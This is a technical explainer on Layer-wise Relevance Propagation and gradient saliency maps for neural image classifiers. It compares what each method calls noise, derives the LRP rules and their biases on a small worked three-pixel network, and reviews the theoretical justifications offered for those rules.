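# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation as a modified saliency method: its claimed noise reduction and its known biases

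## What is a gradient saliency map, and what counts as noise in it?

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, is a method for explaining a neural network's output. Applied to an image classifier, it produces a heatmap the size of the input image, in which each pixel has a score for its part in the network's decision. An older and simpler heatmap, the gradient saliency map, colours each pixel by how much the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps look grainy, and people complain that they are noisy. Much of the case for LRP is that its maps look cleaner.

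### From a class score to a map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each class it knows. That number is the class score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write the score for class c as S_c(x), where x is the image, and define the map as the partial derivative of that score with respect to every pixel:

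M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

Many published maps show only the gradient's absolute value, because in photographs the sign often gives little information about the class. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can produce gradients of opposite sign.

Most networks in this literature use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias term) and passes the result through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The slope of a ReLU is therefore 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. To find the derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel, a program works back from the score one layer at a time. It multiplies the connection weights and ReLU slopes along each path and sums over all the paths that end at that pixel. This procedure is called the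 backward pass, and it applies the chain rule from calculus.

A network small enough to work through by hand will be useful throughout. It has three pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1, two hidden neurons and one score:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − 2x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3 + 0.5)

f = 2h1 + h2

For the image x = (1, 0.5, 0), both hidden neurons equal 1, so f = 3. The first pixel affects the score only through h1, so its gradient is 2 × 2 = 4. The second pixel contributes 2 × (−2) = −4 through h1 and +1 through h2, so its gradient is −3. The third pixel's gradient is −1. The gradient saliency map for this image is therefore (4, −3, −1).

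### Sensitivity and contribution

Those three numbers measure how small changes in the pixels affect the score. Brightening the third pixel from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.9. But the third pixel is black, so it supplies none of the original 3 points. Much of the disagreement over saliency maps comes from confusing sensitivity (what a small change would do) with contribution (what share of the score an input supplies).

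The simplest way to estimate each pixel's contribution is gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. Here it gives (4, −1.5, 0). Smilkov and colleagues accept this reasoning for a linear system y = Wx, where x_i w_i is a natural measure of how much input i adds to y. They also warn that the multiplication makes maps look sharper partly because the photograph is sharp. For example, a black-and-white edge in the image can add an edge to a map that had none.

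The entries of gradient × input add up to 2.5, but the score is 3. The missing 0.5 comes from the bias term in h2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general result. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number k also multiplies the output by k, so gradient × input sums exactly to the score. With bias terms, the sum leaves a remainder equal to each bias term times the score's derivative with respect to it, added up over the network. This remainder need not be small. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations with running averages, acts as a hidden bias term, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden terms are often much larger than the explicit ones.

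Even when its values sum to the correct total, gradient × input does not measure the effect of removing a pixel. Turning the first pixel of the three-pixel network black switches off h1 and lowers the score from 3 to 1, a loss of 2, whereas gradient × input gave that pixel 4. Both maps can also miss an input's effect where the function is flat. Srinivas and Fleuret use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the gradient and gradient × input maps both assign zero to the only input. This is called saturation, and it means that a feature can change the prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists it as the standard failing of raw saliency.

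Srinivas and Fleuret show that for piecewise-linear networks, no saliency map can in general capture both sensitivity and contribution. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias term, which makes D + 1 numbers, but a map holds only D. If the map depends only on the local linear function, one cannot always recover the score from the map and the input. Anyone who makes a saliency map therefore has to choose between sensitivity and contribution, and someone who calls a map noisy may be objecting to that choice.

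### Three things that people call noise

The most common complaint about gradient saliency maps is that they look speckled, with high and low scores side by side and some bright pixels that seem random to a human viewer. Researchers measure this speckle, for instance, by total variation (the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels) or by the amount of fine spatial detail in the map's frequency spectrum. These measures are computed from the map alone, so they don't test whether its scores correctly describe the network.

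A gradient map is unstable if an imperceptible change to the image changes the map a lot. This happens in the three-pixel network whenever the first two pixels are nearly equal. At (0.51, 0.5, 0), the score is 1.04 and the gradient is (4, −3, −1). At (0.49, 0.5, 0), the neuron h1 is off, the score is 1, and the gradient is (0, 1, −1). The score barely changes, but the first pixel goes from most important to irrelevant, and the second pixel's gradient changes sign. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists this sensitivity to perturbation among the persistent weaknesses of gradient explanations.

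The most important complaint about saliency maps as explanations is that they give scores to features that do not matter, such as empty background. Detecting these misplaced scores requires knowing which features matter, which is what the map was supposed to show. Researchers therefore use a proxy. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, drew masks around the objects in 100 images and added up the attribution that fell outside them.

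These three kinds of noise can vary independently. A uniformly grey map has no speckle and is perfectly stable, but it is useless. Blurring a map removes speckle but can leave the same total score on the background. So when a method is said to "reduce noise", readers need to know which of the three it reduces and whether anyone measured the others.

### Where the noise might come from

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the derivative of the class score may fluctuate sharply under changes to the image too small to see. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border, and ordinary training does not favour a smooth derivative. To illustrate this, they moved an image along a random line in input space, so short that the images at its two ends look identical and the classifier gets every step right. The three derivatives at one chosen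 pixel, one per colour channel, varied widely along the line, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_c(x + noise)

They found little visible gain beyond 50 samples, and the maps looked best with a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. They judged the maps by eye, using 200 random images, and acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes.

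*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still gives the same explanation for smoothing its own maps, and uses about the same settings. Later work describes the effect of the averaging more exactly. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, so SmoothGrad is a correct map of a slightly different function. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that the procedure also adds some noise, because up to 12.6 per cent of the random samples fall outside the range of valid pixel values.

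Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, formalize the conjecture. They treat the network's output as a sum of waves and note that differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, which makes the gradient a high-pass filter. A ripple such as 0.001 · sin(1000x) changes the score by at most a thousandth, but its derivative ranges from −1 to 1 and can drown out everything else in the map. Averaging over noisy copies of the image is a low-pass filter, so the two together let through a band of frequencies whose position depends on the noise level. They prove that two noise levels can therefore give contradictory maps of the same network and image in the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients.

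Another explanation attributes the noise to network depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied why very deep networks are hard to train, rather than heatmaps. They compared a network's gradients at different inputs. In a toy network that maps one number to one number, with a single hidden layer, the gradient plotted along a line of inputs resembles a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembles white noise. For fully connected networks, they derived how the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs shrinks as the number of layers L increases.

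| Network | Correlation of gradients | For L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | about 0.001 |
| Residual, without batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | about 0.06 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | roughly 1/√L | about 0.3 |

(A residual network has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.) The decay occurs because the gradient is a sum over all paths of switched-on neurons, and two inputs share only the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the neurons in a layer and that, for any two inputs, a quarter of the layer's neurons are on for both. The number of paths that are on for each input then grows with depth much faster than the number the two inputs share.

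The derivation holds for randomly initialised, untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. Although people usually want explanations of trained networks, the result has become a common explanation for noisy maps. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites it for the claim that gradient noise increases with depth, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather forecasting, notes that earlier work explains fragile maps this way.

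Measurements on trained networks fit the gradient-shattering explanation less well. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) found that depth hardly changed the amount of fine detail in gradient maps. Skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation increased the detail considerably. They note that their skip-connection result is in tension with Balduzzi and colleagues. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the correlation between gradients at two inputs measures instability, while the spatial detail of a single map measures speckle. Still, the evidence doesn't support the claim that the maps of trained networks get more speckled with depth because their gradients shatter.

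Kim and colleagues looked for the cause of the noise in the forward pass. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if a path of active neurons connects it to the score. If a network does not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, such paths remain for the background, and small values multiply into large ones in the backward pass. To test this, they replaced the upper-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random pixels. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps assigned scores to the patch. In a second experiment, they switched off activations inside a network and found that those belonging to the object mattered far more to the decision than those belonging to the background. Yet the network seemed to pass on both about equally, though they judged this by eye and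 left it to others to quantify.

The patch experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the quantitative version, every image carried the same patch, so the network had no chance to learn to ignore changes to it. The gradient on the patch is therefore accurate, because altering the patch changes the score. Kim and colleagues found that the network is sensitive to something the task does not need, which is hardly a fault in the map.

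### Might the noisy map be right?

Smilkov and colleagues allowed that pixels scattered across the image may really be central to the decision. Brocki and Chung (2020) make the same concession at the end of *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, a paper about the distortions that denoising can introduce. They say a noisy map may describe a model accurately if the model uses only a few pixels.

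Mehrpanah and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLUs and with smoothed versions of the ReLU, and found that sharper activation functions gave more speckled maps. On Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, their measure of fine detail in the plain gradient map was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the smoother one. Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286. On this account, the speckle reflects the network's reliance on sharp, high-frequency features, and smoothing it away produces a map of a substitute model. The smoother networks' lower accuracy at the end of training is consistent with this. Their measure of unfaithfulness is weaker evidence, because it is the change in fine detail relative to the plain gradient map, which therefore scores perfectly by definition.

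Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) argue the opposite in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They traced the fine detail through ResNet50, a residual network of 50 layers, and found that it increased sharply at every max-pooling layer. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and none to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The same increases appeared in an untrained ResNet50, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the detail shows what a network has learned to rely on. A network with average-pooling had much less of the pattern. When they filtered out the high frequencies, the gradient still predicted small changes in the network's score almost as well as before. The filtered maps also did better on a faithfulness test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of their saliency. Some of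 that gain is to be expected, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off frequency to maximise faithfulness on training images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats their diagnosis and adds the filter to the gradient methods it compares.

Both sides may be right about what they measured. A max-pooling layer responds to an infinitely small change in one pixel and ignores the same change in the pixel beside it, but a larger change might make a different pixel the maximum. The speckle can therefore be an exact derivative and still be a poor guide to the regions the class depends on.

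Some of the noise seems to come from the model, because training can change it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool a classifier) often have sharper and sparser gradients. The benefit of adding random noise during training is less certain. Smilkov and colleagues thought it made their maps cleaner, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found a negligible effect on fine detail. If the noise does come from the model, a method that removes it from the map afterwards may hide a real property of the model.

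### Changing the backward pass

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noise into those that average over added noise, like SmoothGrad, and those that alter the backward pass. The second group, called modified backpropagation, replaces the derivative with another rule. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. The Rectified Gradient of Kim and colleagues is stricter. At each ReLU it multiplies the neuron's activation by the signal arriving from above, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ. Kim and colleagues set τ for each layer at a high percentile of these products (the 98th in most of their comparisons). At the end, the method multiplies by the input and keeps the positive results; with τ = 0 this is Guided Backpropagation times the input. In the three-pixel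 network the products are 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. With τ = 1.5 only h1 passes its signal on, which gives (4, −4, 0), then (4, −2, 0) after multiplication by the input, and finally (4, 0, 0). The map looks clean, with one bright pixel, but the score still depends on the other two. The final multiplication also creates what Brocki and Chung call an input bias against dark pixels. LRP modifies the backward pass in another way, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes as sending the prediction itself back through the network in portions, rather than a sensitivity.

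## What does LRP change in the backward pass?

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide a classifier's score among the pixels of the image. They looked for one number R_i per pixel, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it, so that the numbers add up to the score:

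f(x) ≈ Σ R_i

R_i is the relevance of pixel i. Bach and colleagues use it to measure contribution, not sensitivity.

### Passing the score down the layers

In a linear model without a bias term, the score is already a sum of one contribution per input. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the gradient map of such a model is the same for every image, whether or not a given feature is present.

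Bach and colleagues divided a deep network's score one layer at a time because the score is not a simple sum of pixel contributions. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its score, usually the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and each of those adds up the portions it receives from the layer above. Repeating this down to the pixels produces the relevance map and takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass.

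If every neuron hands on exactly as much relevance as it received, the total stays the same in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k (upper layer) = Σ_j R_j (lower layer) = … = Σ_i R_i (pixels)

Bach and colleagues call this conservation and define LRP by it. They stress that their definition is a set of constraints, not an algorithm, so procedures that give different results can all count as LRP.

Conservation alone is a weak constraint. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose score they divide in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but every input gets the same sign as the score, including inputs that counted against it. The flat rule, which Samek and colleagues list as a way to make coarser maps, is more extreme. It gives all the inputs of a neuron equal shares whatever their weights, and it still conserves relevance perfectly.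 Adding up to the score is therefore no evidence that a map is faithful. LRP is defined mostly by a further decision to base each neuron's share on what it contributed when the network processed the image.

### The rules

Let a_j be the activation of neuron j in the lower layer (in the lowest layer, the value of pixel j), and let w_jk be the weight of its connection to neuron k above. Their product, z_jk = a_j w_jk, is the contribution of j to k. The sum of all contributions to k, plus the bias b_k, is z_k, the input to k's activation function. R_k is the relevance of neuron k, which LRP divides among the neuron's inputs.

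**LRP-0** divides it in proportion to the signed contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

A neuron whose contribution has the opposite sign to the total gets a negative fraction, so the other fractions add up to more than 1. The fractions can become very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. In the three-pixel network with the image (0.51, 0.5, 0), h1 receives 1.02 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, so the total is 0.02 and the fractions are 51 and −50.

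**LRP-ε** keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small number ε with the same sign as z_k:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k))) · R_k

With ε = 0.1, the fractions 51 and −50 shrink to about 8.5 and −8.3. They add up to a sixth, so five sixths of the neuron's relevance is lost. Samek and colleagues consider this loss useful because it reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory. The ratio between the shares of a neuron's inputs stays the same.

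**LRP-β** treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write z⁺ for max(z, 0) and z⁻ for min(z, 0). Then

R_j = Σ_k ((1+β) · z_jk⁺ / Σ_l z_lk⁺ − β · z_jk⁻ / Σ_l z_lk⁻) · R_k

where l runs over all the inputs of neuron k and β is zero or more. Older papers call this LRP-αβ, with α = 1+β. At β = 0 the second term vanishes and only positive contributions receive relevance. This is the positive-only rule, also known as the z⁺ rule.

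**LRP-γ** is a compromise that keeps the negative contributions but boosts the positive ones:

R_j = Σ_k ((z_jk + γ z_jk⁺) / Σ_l (z_lk + γ z_lk⁺)) · R_k

At γ = 0 this is LRP-0. As γ grows, the fraction tends to z_jk⁺ / Σ_l z_lk⁺, which is the positive-only rule, because dividing the numerator and denominator by γ turns the unboosted terms into z_jk/γ and z_lk/γ, which shrink towards zero. Samek and colleagues boost the positive weights, whereas the formula above boosts the positive contributions. The two versions agree as long as no activation is negative, which ReLUs guarantee everywhere except possibly at the pixels.

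### The three-pixel network, rule by rule

For the image (1, 0.5, 0), the score is 3, with h1 contributing 2 and h2 contributing 1. Both contributions are positive, so LRP-0, LRP-γ and the positive-only rule all give h1 a relevance of 2 and h2 a relevance of 1. The three rules differ only in the next step.

Neuron h1 received 2 from the first pixel and −1 from the second, for a total of 1. LRP-0 therefore gives the first pixel 2/1 of h1's relevance, which is 4, and the second pixel −1/1 of it, which is −2. Neuron h2 received 0.5 from the second pixel, nothing from the black third pixel and 0.5 from its bias term. Half of its relevance, 0.5, therefore goes to the second pixel, and the other half stays with the bias term. The second pixel's total is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the map is (4, −1.5, 0), the same map that gradient × input gave.

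The positive-only rule excludes the −1 at h1, so the first pixel gets all of h1's relevance. If the calculation at h2 leaves out the bias term, the second pixel gets all of h2's relevance, and the map is (2, 1, 0).

LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive contributions. The contributions at h1 become 4 and −1, which sum to 3, so the first pixel gets 4/3 of h1's relevance of 2 and the second gets −1/3 of it. Adding the 1 from h2 to the second pixel gives about (2.67, 0.33, 0).

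| Rule | Bias term | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | kept | (4, −1.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| LRP-0 | dropped | (4, −1, 0) | 3 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | dropped | (2.67, 0.33, 0) | 3 |
| Positive-only | dropped | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Positive-only | kept | (2, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 |

The positive-only rule changes the second pixel from evidence against the class to evidence for it. Turning that pixel black raises the score from 3 to 4.5, so on this test the negative sign from LRP-0 is right, and its value of −1.5 also matches the size of the change. Turning the first pixel black, however, lowers the score by 2, which matches the positive-only rule and is half of what LRP-0 assigns. The positive-only rule gets the second pixel wrong because that pixel lowers the score by subtracting from h1, and the rule leaves out negative contributions.

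Under LRP-γ, the sign of a pixel's relevance depends on γ, a constant that the user picks, so readers need to know γ to interpret it. With the bias term dropped, the second pixel's relevance is 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ), which is negative for γ below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and positive above.

When β is above 0, LRP-β conserves relevance only at neurons with contributions of both signs, because the weights 1+β and −β add up to 1 only when both terms are present. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, observe that the literature leaves this condition implicit. Implementations drop the term for the missing sign, so a neuron with only positive contributions passes on 1+β times the relevance it received. In the three-pixel network, neither the output nor h2 has a negative contribution. With β = 1 and bias terms dropped, the map is (8, 0,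 0), which adds up to 8 although the score is 3. Gibaru and Nyiri switch to the positive-only rule at neurons whose contributions are all positive, which gives (4, −1, 0).

That repaired map is the same as LRP-0 with the bias term dropped. The two match because, as Gibaru and Nyiri show, LRP-0 is LRP-β with a different β at each neuron, such that 1+β equals the sum of the positive contributions divided by the net total of all contributions. At h1 this ratio is 2/1, so β happens to be 1. For the image (0.51, 0.5, 0) it is 1.02/0.02, so β is 50. LRP-0 is therefore equivalent to using a larger β wherever positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

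### Why the simplest rule gives gradient × input

The agreement between LRP-0 and gradient × input in the example holds for every ReLU network. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of each neuron equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, so R_k = a_k g_k, where g_k = ∂f/∂a_k. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative is 1. Substituting it into LRP-0 gives

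R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · a_k g_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · g_k

The chain rule gives the derivative with respect to a_j as

∂f/∂a_j = Σ_k w_jk · σ′(z_k) · g_k

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The two sums differ only in that LRP-0 has the ratio a_k / z_k, output over input, where the chain rule has the slope. For a ReLU the two are equal, both 1 when the neuron is on and both 0 when it is off. Hence R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j in the layer below as well, and the same step repeats down to the pixels, where R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

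*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) states the result for LRP-ε with negligible ε. It credits earlier proofs to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans and colleagues, both from 2016. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the equivalence only for networks without bias terms. The proof also holds for networks with bias terms, provided the bias term stays in the denominator. Dropping it changes the second pixel's relevance from −1.5 to −1, which breaks the equivalence.

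If ε is too large to ignore, the ratio for an active ReLU becomes z_k / (z_k + ε). LRP-ε is then gradient × input with the backward signal at each active neuron multiplied by this ratio, which is near 1 where z_k is much larger than ε and near 0 where it is much smaller.

With other activation functions, replacing the slope by the ratio changes the result. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs, so its slope at z = 3 is only about 0.01, but its ratio of output to input there is about 0.33. Ancona and colleagues note that for functions that pass through zero, like this one and the ReLU, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so a saturated neuron still passes relevance down. The sigmoid instead outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50, while its slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful maps in networks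 with sigmoids, and they suspect the cause is these very large ratios, which concentrate relevance on a few inputs.

For ReLU networks, the simplest form of LRP, called LRP-0, is the same as gradient × input, so it cannot produce a cleaner map. If its map looks better than a plain gradient map, the whole improvement comes from multiplying by the image, which Smilkov and colleagues warned can sharpen a map by copying edges from the image. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that LRP-0 closely follows the function and its gradient, becomes noisy in deep networks, and suits only simple functions such as the top few layers. In the same chapter, they list freedom from gradient shattering as an advantage of propagation methods in general, but this can only be true of rules other than LRP-0.

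### LRP as a product of matrices

The chain rule computes the gradient as a product of matrices, one per layer. Each matrix is the layer's Jacobian, which has one column per neuron containing that neuron's derivatives with respect to its inputs. In the three-pixel network, with both hidden neurons on, the columns are (2, −2, 0) for h1 and (0, 1, −1) for h2, and the output's column is (2, 1). The gradient is the sum of the hidden neurons' columns weighted by the entries of the output's column, 2 · (2, −2, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, −1) = (4, −3, −1).

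*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* writes LRP in the same form, but replaces each Jacobian with a matrix whose entry for input j and neuron k is the fraction of R_k that goes to j. For the positive-only rule with bias terms dropped, the columns are (1, 0, 0) for h1, (0, 1, 0) for h2 and (2/3, 1/3) for the output. Multiplying the matrices gives (2/3, 1/3, 0), and multiplying that by the score of 3 gives the map (2, 1, 0). Under LRP-0, again without bias terms, the column for h1 is (2, −1, 0).

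Each of these columns sums to one, which is conservation in matrix form, whereas Jacobian columns can have any sum. Doubling every weight and the bias going into h1 would double its Jacobian column but leave its column of fractions unchanged. The relevance of h1 might still change, because h1 would make up a larger part of the score.

How much this limits the values depends on the rule. Under the positive-only rule, every fraction lies between 0 and 1, so no pixel can receive more than the score when the score is positive. When negative entries are allowed, a column can sum to one and still contain large numbers, such as 51 and −50. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* proves that under LRP-β with β above 0, the positive relevance after t layers is at most 2^(t−1) · (1+β)^t times the score. For β = 1 and ten layers, this worst-case bound is about 524,000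 times the score, which still allows a great deal of cancellation between positive and negative relevance. LRP-0 has no such bound, because its fractions can be arbitrarily large.

### What people do in practice

A real network has more than weighted sums in it, and an LRP map depends on how the user handles the rest.

LRP normally passes relevance from an activation function's output to its input unchanged, even for smooth functions such as the GELU, where a gradient calculation would multiply by the slope. A ReLU that is off needs no special treatment, because its activation of zero gives it a zero share of the relevance from the layer above.

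Before running LRP on a trained network, users merge batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, because it would otherwise count as a layer with its own weights. The merged network computes the same function.

At a max-pooling layer, LRP usually sends all the relevance to the largest value in the window, just as the gradient does. The backward pass through that layer is then unchanged, whichever rule the user picks for the other layers. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that under every rule they consider, the map can jump when a different value becomes the maximum. The checkerboard pattern that Muzellec and colleagues traced to max-pooling can therefore appear in LRP maps too. An average-pooling layer is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

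The user can handle a bias term in at least three ways. One is to leave the bias term's share of the relevance with the bias, so that the map adds up to less or more than the score. Another is to drop the bias from the denominator, so that the inputs absorb its share. The third is to spread its share evenly over the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in their linear example. For LRP-0 in the three-pixel network, these choices give (4, −1.5, 0), (4, −1, 0) and (4, −1.25, 0.25), the last of which assigns some relevance even to the black pixel.

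In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) treat the choice of rule for each layer as part of the method. Following that overview and a 2020 paper by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-ε for the fully connected layers at the top of an image classifier and for the topmost convolutional layers, and LRP-γ or LRP-β for the layers below. The pixel layer has its own rule, such as the bounded-input rule, because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. Networks that multiply two signals, as transformers do in their attention layers, need further rules.

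They favour positive contributions in the lower layers partly for a practical reason. In a deep stack of convolutions, they say, it can be hard to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel, so it is more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. That is a sensible aim for a picture that people have to read, but the rule loses some of the detail about signs that Bach and colleagues originally wanted from relevance.

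*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a typical application, uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layer and LRP-β in the convolutional layers. It sets ε to 1, which may not be small compared with a neuron's input. In the three-pixel network, ε = 1 at h1 would halve the relevance that h1 passes on.

The advice for unfamiliar networks is less settled. Samek and colleagues suggest the positive-only rule in every hidden layer as a default, since it has no constant to set, but they report that it tends to be too unselective on typical image classifiers. They still used it for the image side of a network that answers questions about pictures, because it had beaten a mixture of LRP-β and LRP-ε in earlier quantitative tests. Where an objective measure of explanation quality exists, they propose trying combinations of rules and keeping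 the best. This is reasonable, but a high score on that measure is then weak evidence that the map is right. It also makes "LRP" an incomplete description of a method, since two studies that use LRP may have different rules, constants and treatments of the bias terms.

### Can the rules be derived from something deeper?

The usual justification is Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework that Montavon and co-authors published in 2017. It starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a reference point x̃:

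f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(x̃)

If x̃ is a root point, so f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs. Bach and colleagues had already discussed doing this for the whole classifier at once, with a root on the decision boundary. Samek and colleagues explain that this works badly for deep networks because a space with thousands of dimensions has many root points, few of which resemble real images, and because the gradient of the whole network is noisy.

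Deep Taylor Decomposition applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. It models the relevance of neuron k as the neuron's activation times a constant c_k:

R_k ≈ c_k · ReLU(Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

The share of input j is (a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k, where ã is a root point for that neuron alone. Since an active ReLU is linear, the expansion has no error term. Different root points lead to different LRP rules.

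In the three-pixel network, for example, neuron h1 has relevance 2 · ReLU(2x1 − 2x2), which equals 2 for the image (1, 0.5, 0). The relevance is zero wherever x1 = x2, so every such point is a possible root.

| Root (x1, x2) | Corresponding rule | Division of h1's relevance | Distance from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | LRP-0 | (4, −2) | 1.12 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2.67, −0.67) | 0.69 |
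| (0.5, 0.5) | Positive-only | (2, 0) | 0.50 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | w² rule | (1, 1) | 0.35 |
| (1, 1) | none of these | (0, 2) | 0.50 |

(The w² rule, which Samek and colleagues list for input layers whose values have no fixed limits, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values.)

Samek and colleagues argue that LRP-0 is noisy because its root, the origin, lies far from the actual input and brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. They say the closer roots of LRP-ε and LRP-γ put the explanation in a better context. The distances in the table are consistent with this argument for LRP-γ. But the closest root assigns half the credit to the second pixel, even though that pixel lowers h1. The root (1, 1) is exactly as close as the positive-only rule's root, and it assigns that pixel all the credit. Conservation can't be used to choose between the roots,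 because every row adds up to 2.

Each row is correct for a different comparison. Relative to a black image, the second pixel lowers h1. Relative to a white image, h1 is on only because the second pixel is darker than the first. The framework can derive a rule once someone has chosen the comparison, but it gives little reason for the choice. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examine the framework critically in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*, and the freedom to choose root points is the part most open to criticism.

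Treating c_k as constant is another weak point. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, c_k is the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron, which is constant as long as the same neurons stay on. Under the positive-only rule, each step down multiplies the relevance by the ratio of a neuron's net input to its positive input. Gibaru and Nyiri show that this ratio changes with the image even when no neuron switches on or off. Samek and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing informally that two nested sums dilute the dependence on the activations, but they give no bound on the error. The framework also doesn't cover every rule in use. Samek and colleagues say that the positive-only rule is the only version of LRP-β with a Taylor derivation.

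Gibaru and Nyiri propose a different foundation from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. They treat relevance as a flow that runs backward through the network and is conserved at every neuron. They then look for the conserved flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of a chosen reference, as measured by relative entropy. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, using the positive contributions gives the positive-only rule, and using a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives LRP-β.

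The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the word "derivation" suggests. Whenever the reference has a nonzero total at each neuron, some conserved flow matches its proportions exactly, so the smallest distance is zero and the optimisation returns the proportions it was given. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee that the resulting map is faithful.

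## Does LRP reduce noise, and how?

People who recommend LRP for reducing noise mostly use "noise" to mean instability. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) starts from shattered gradients. According to the review, the number of places where a ReLU network's gradient jumps grows exponentially with depth in the worst case, and any explanation built on that gradient inherits the noise. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, by Alexander Binder, Nastaran Takmil-Homayouni and Urun Dogan, presents LRP as one of several modified gradients that people use because plain gradients are noisy. The paper measures instability, specifically how much a map varies across altered copies of one image.

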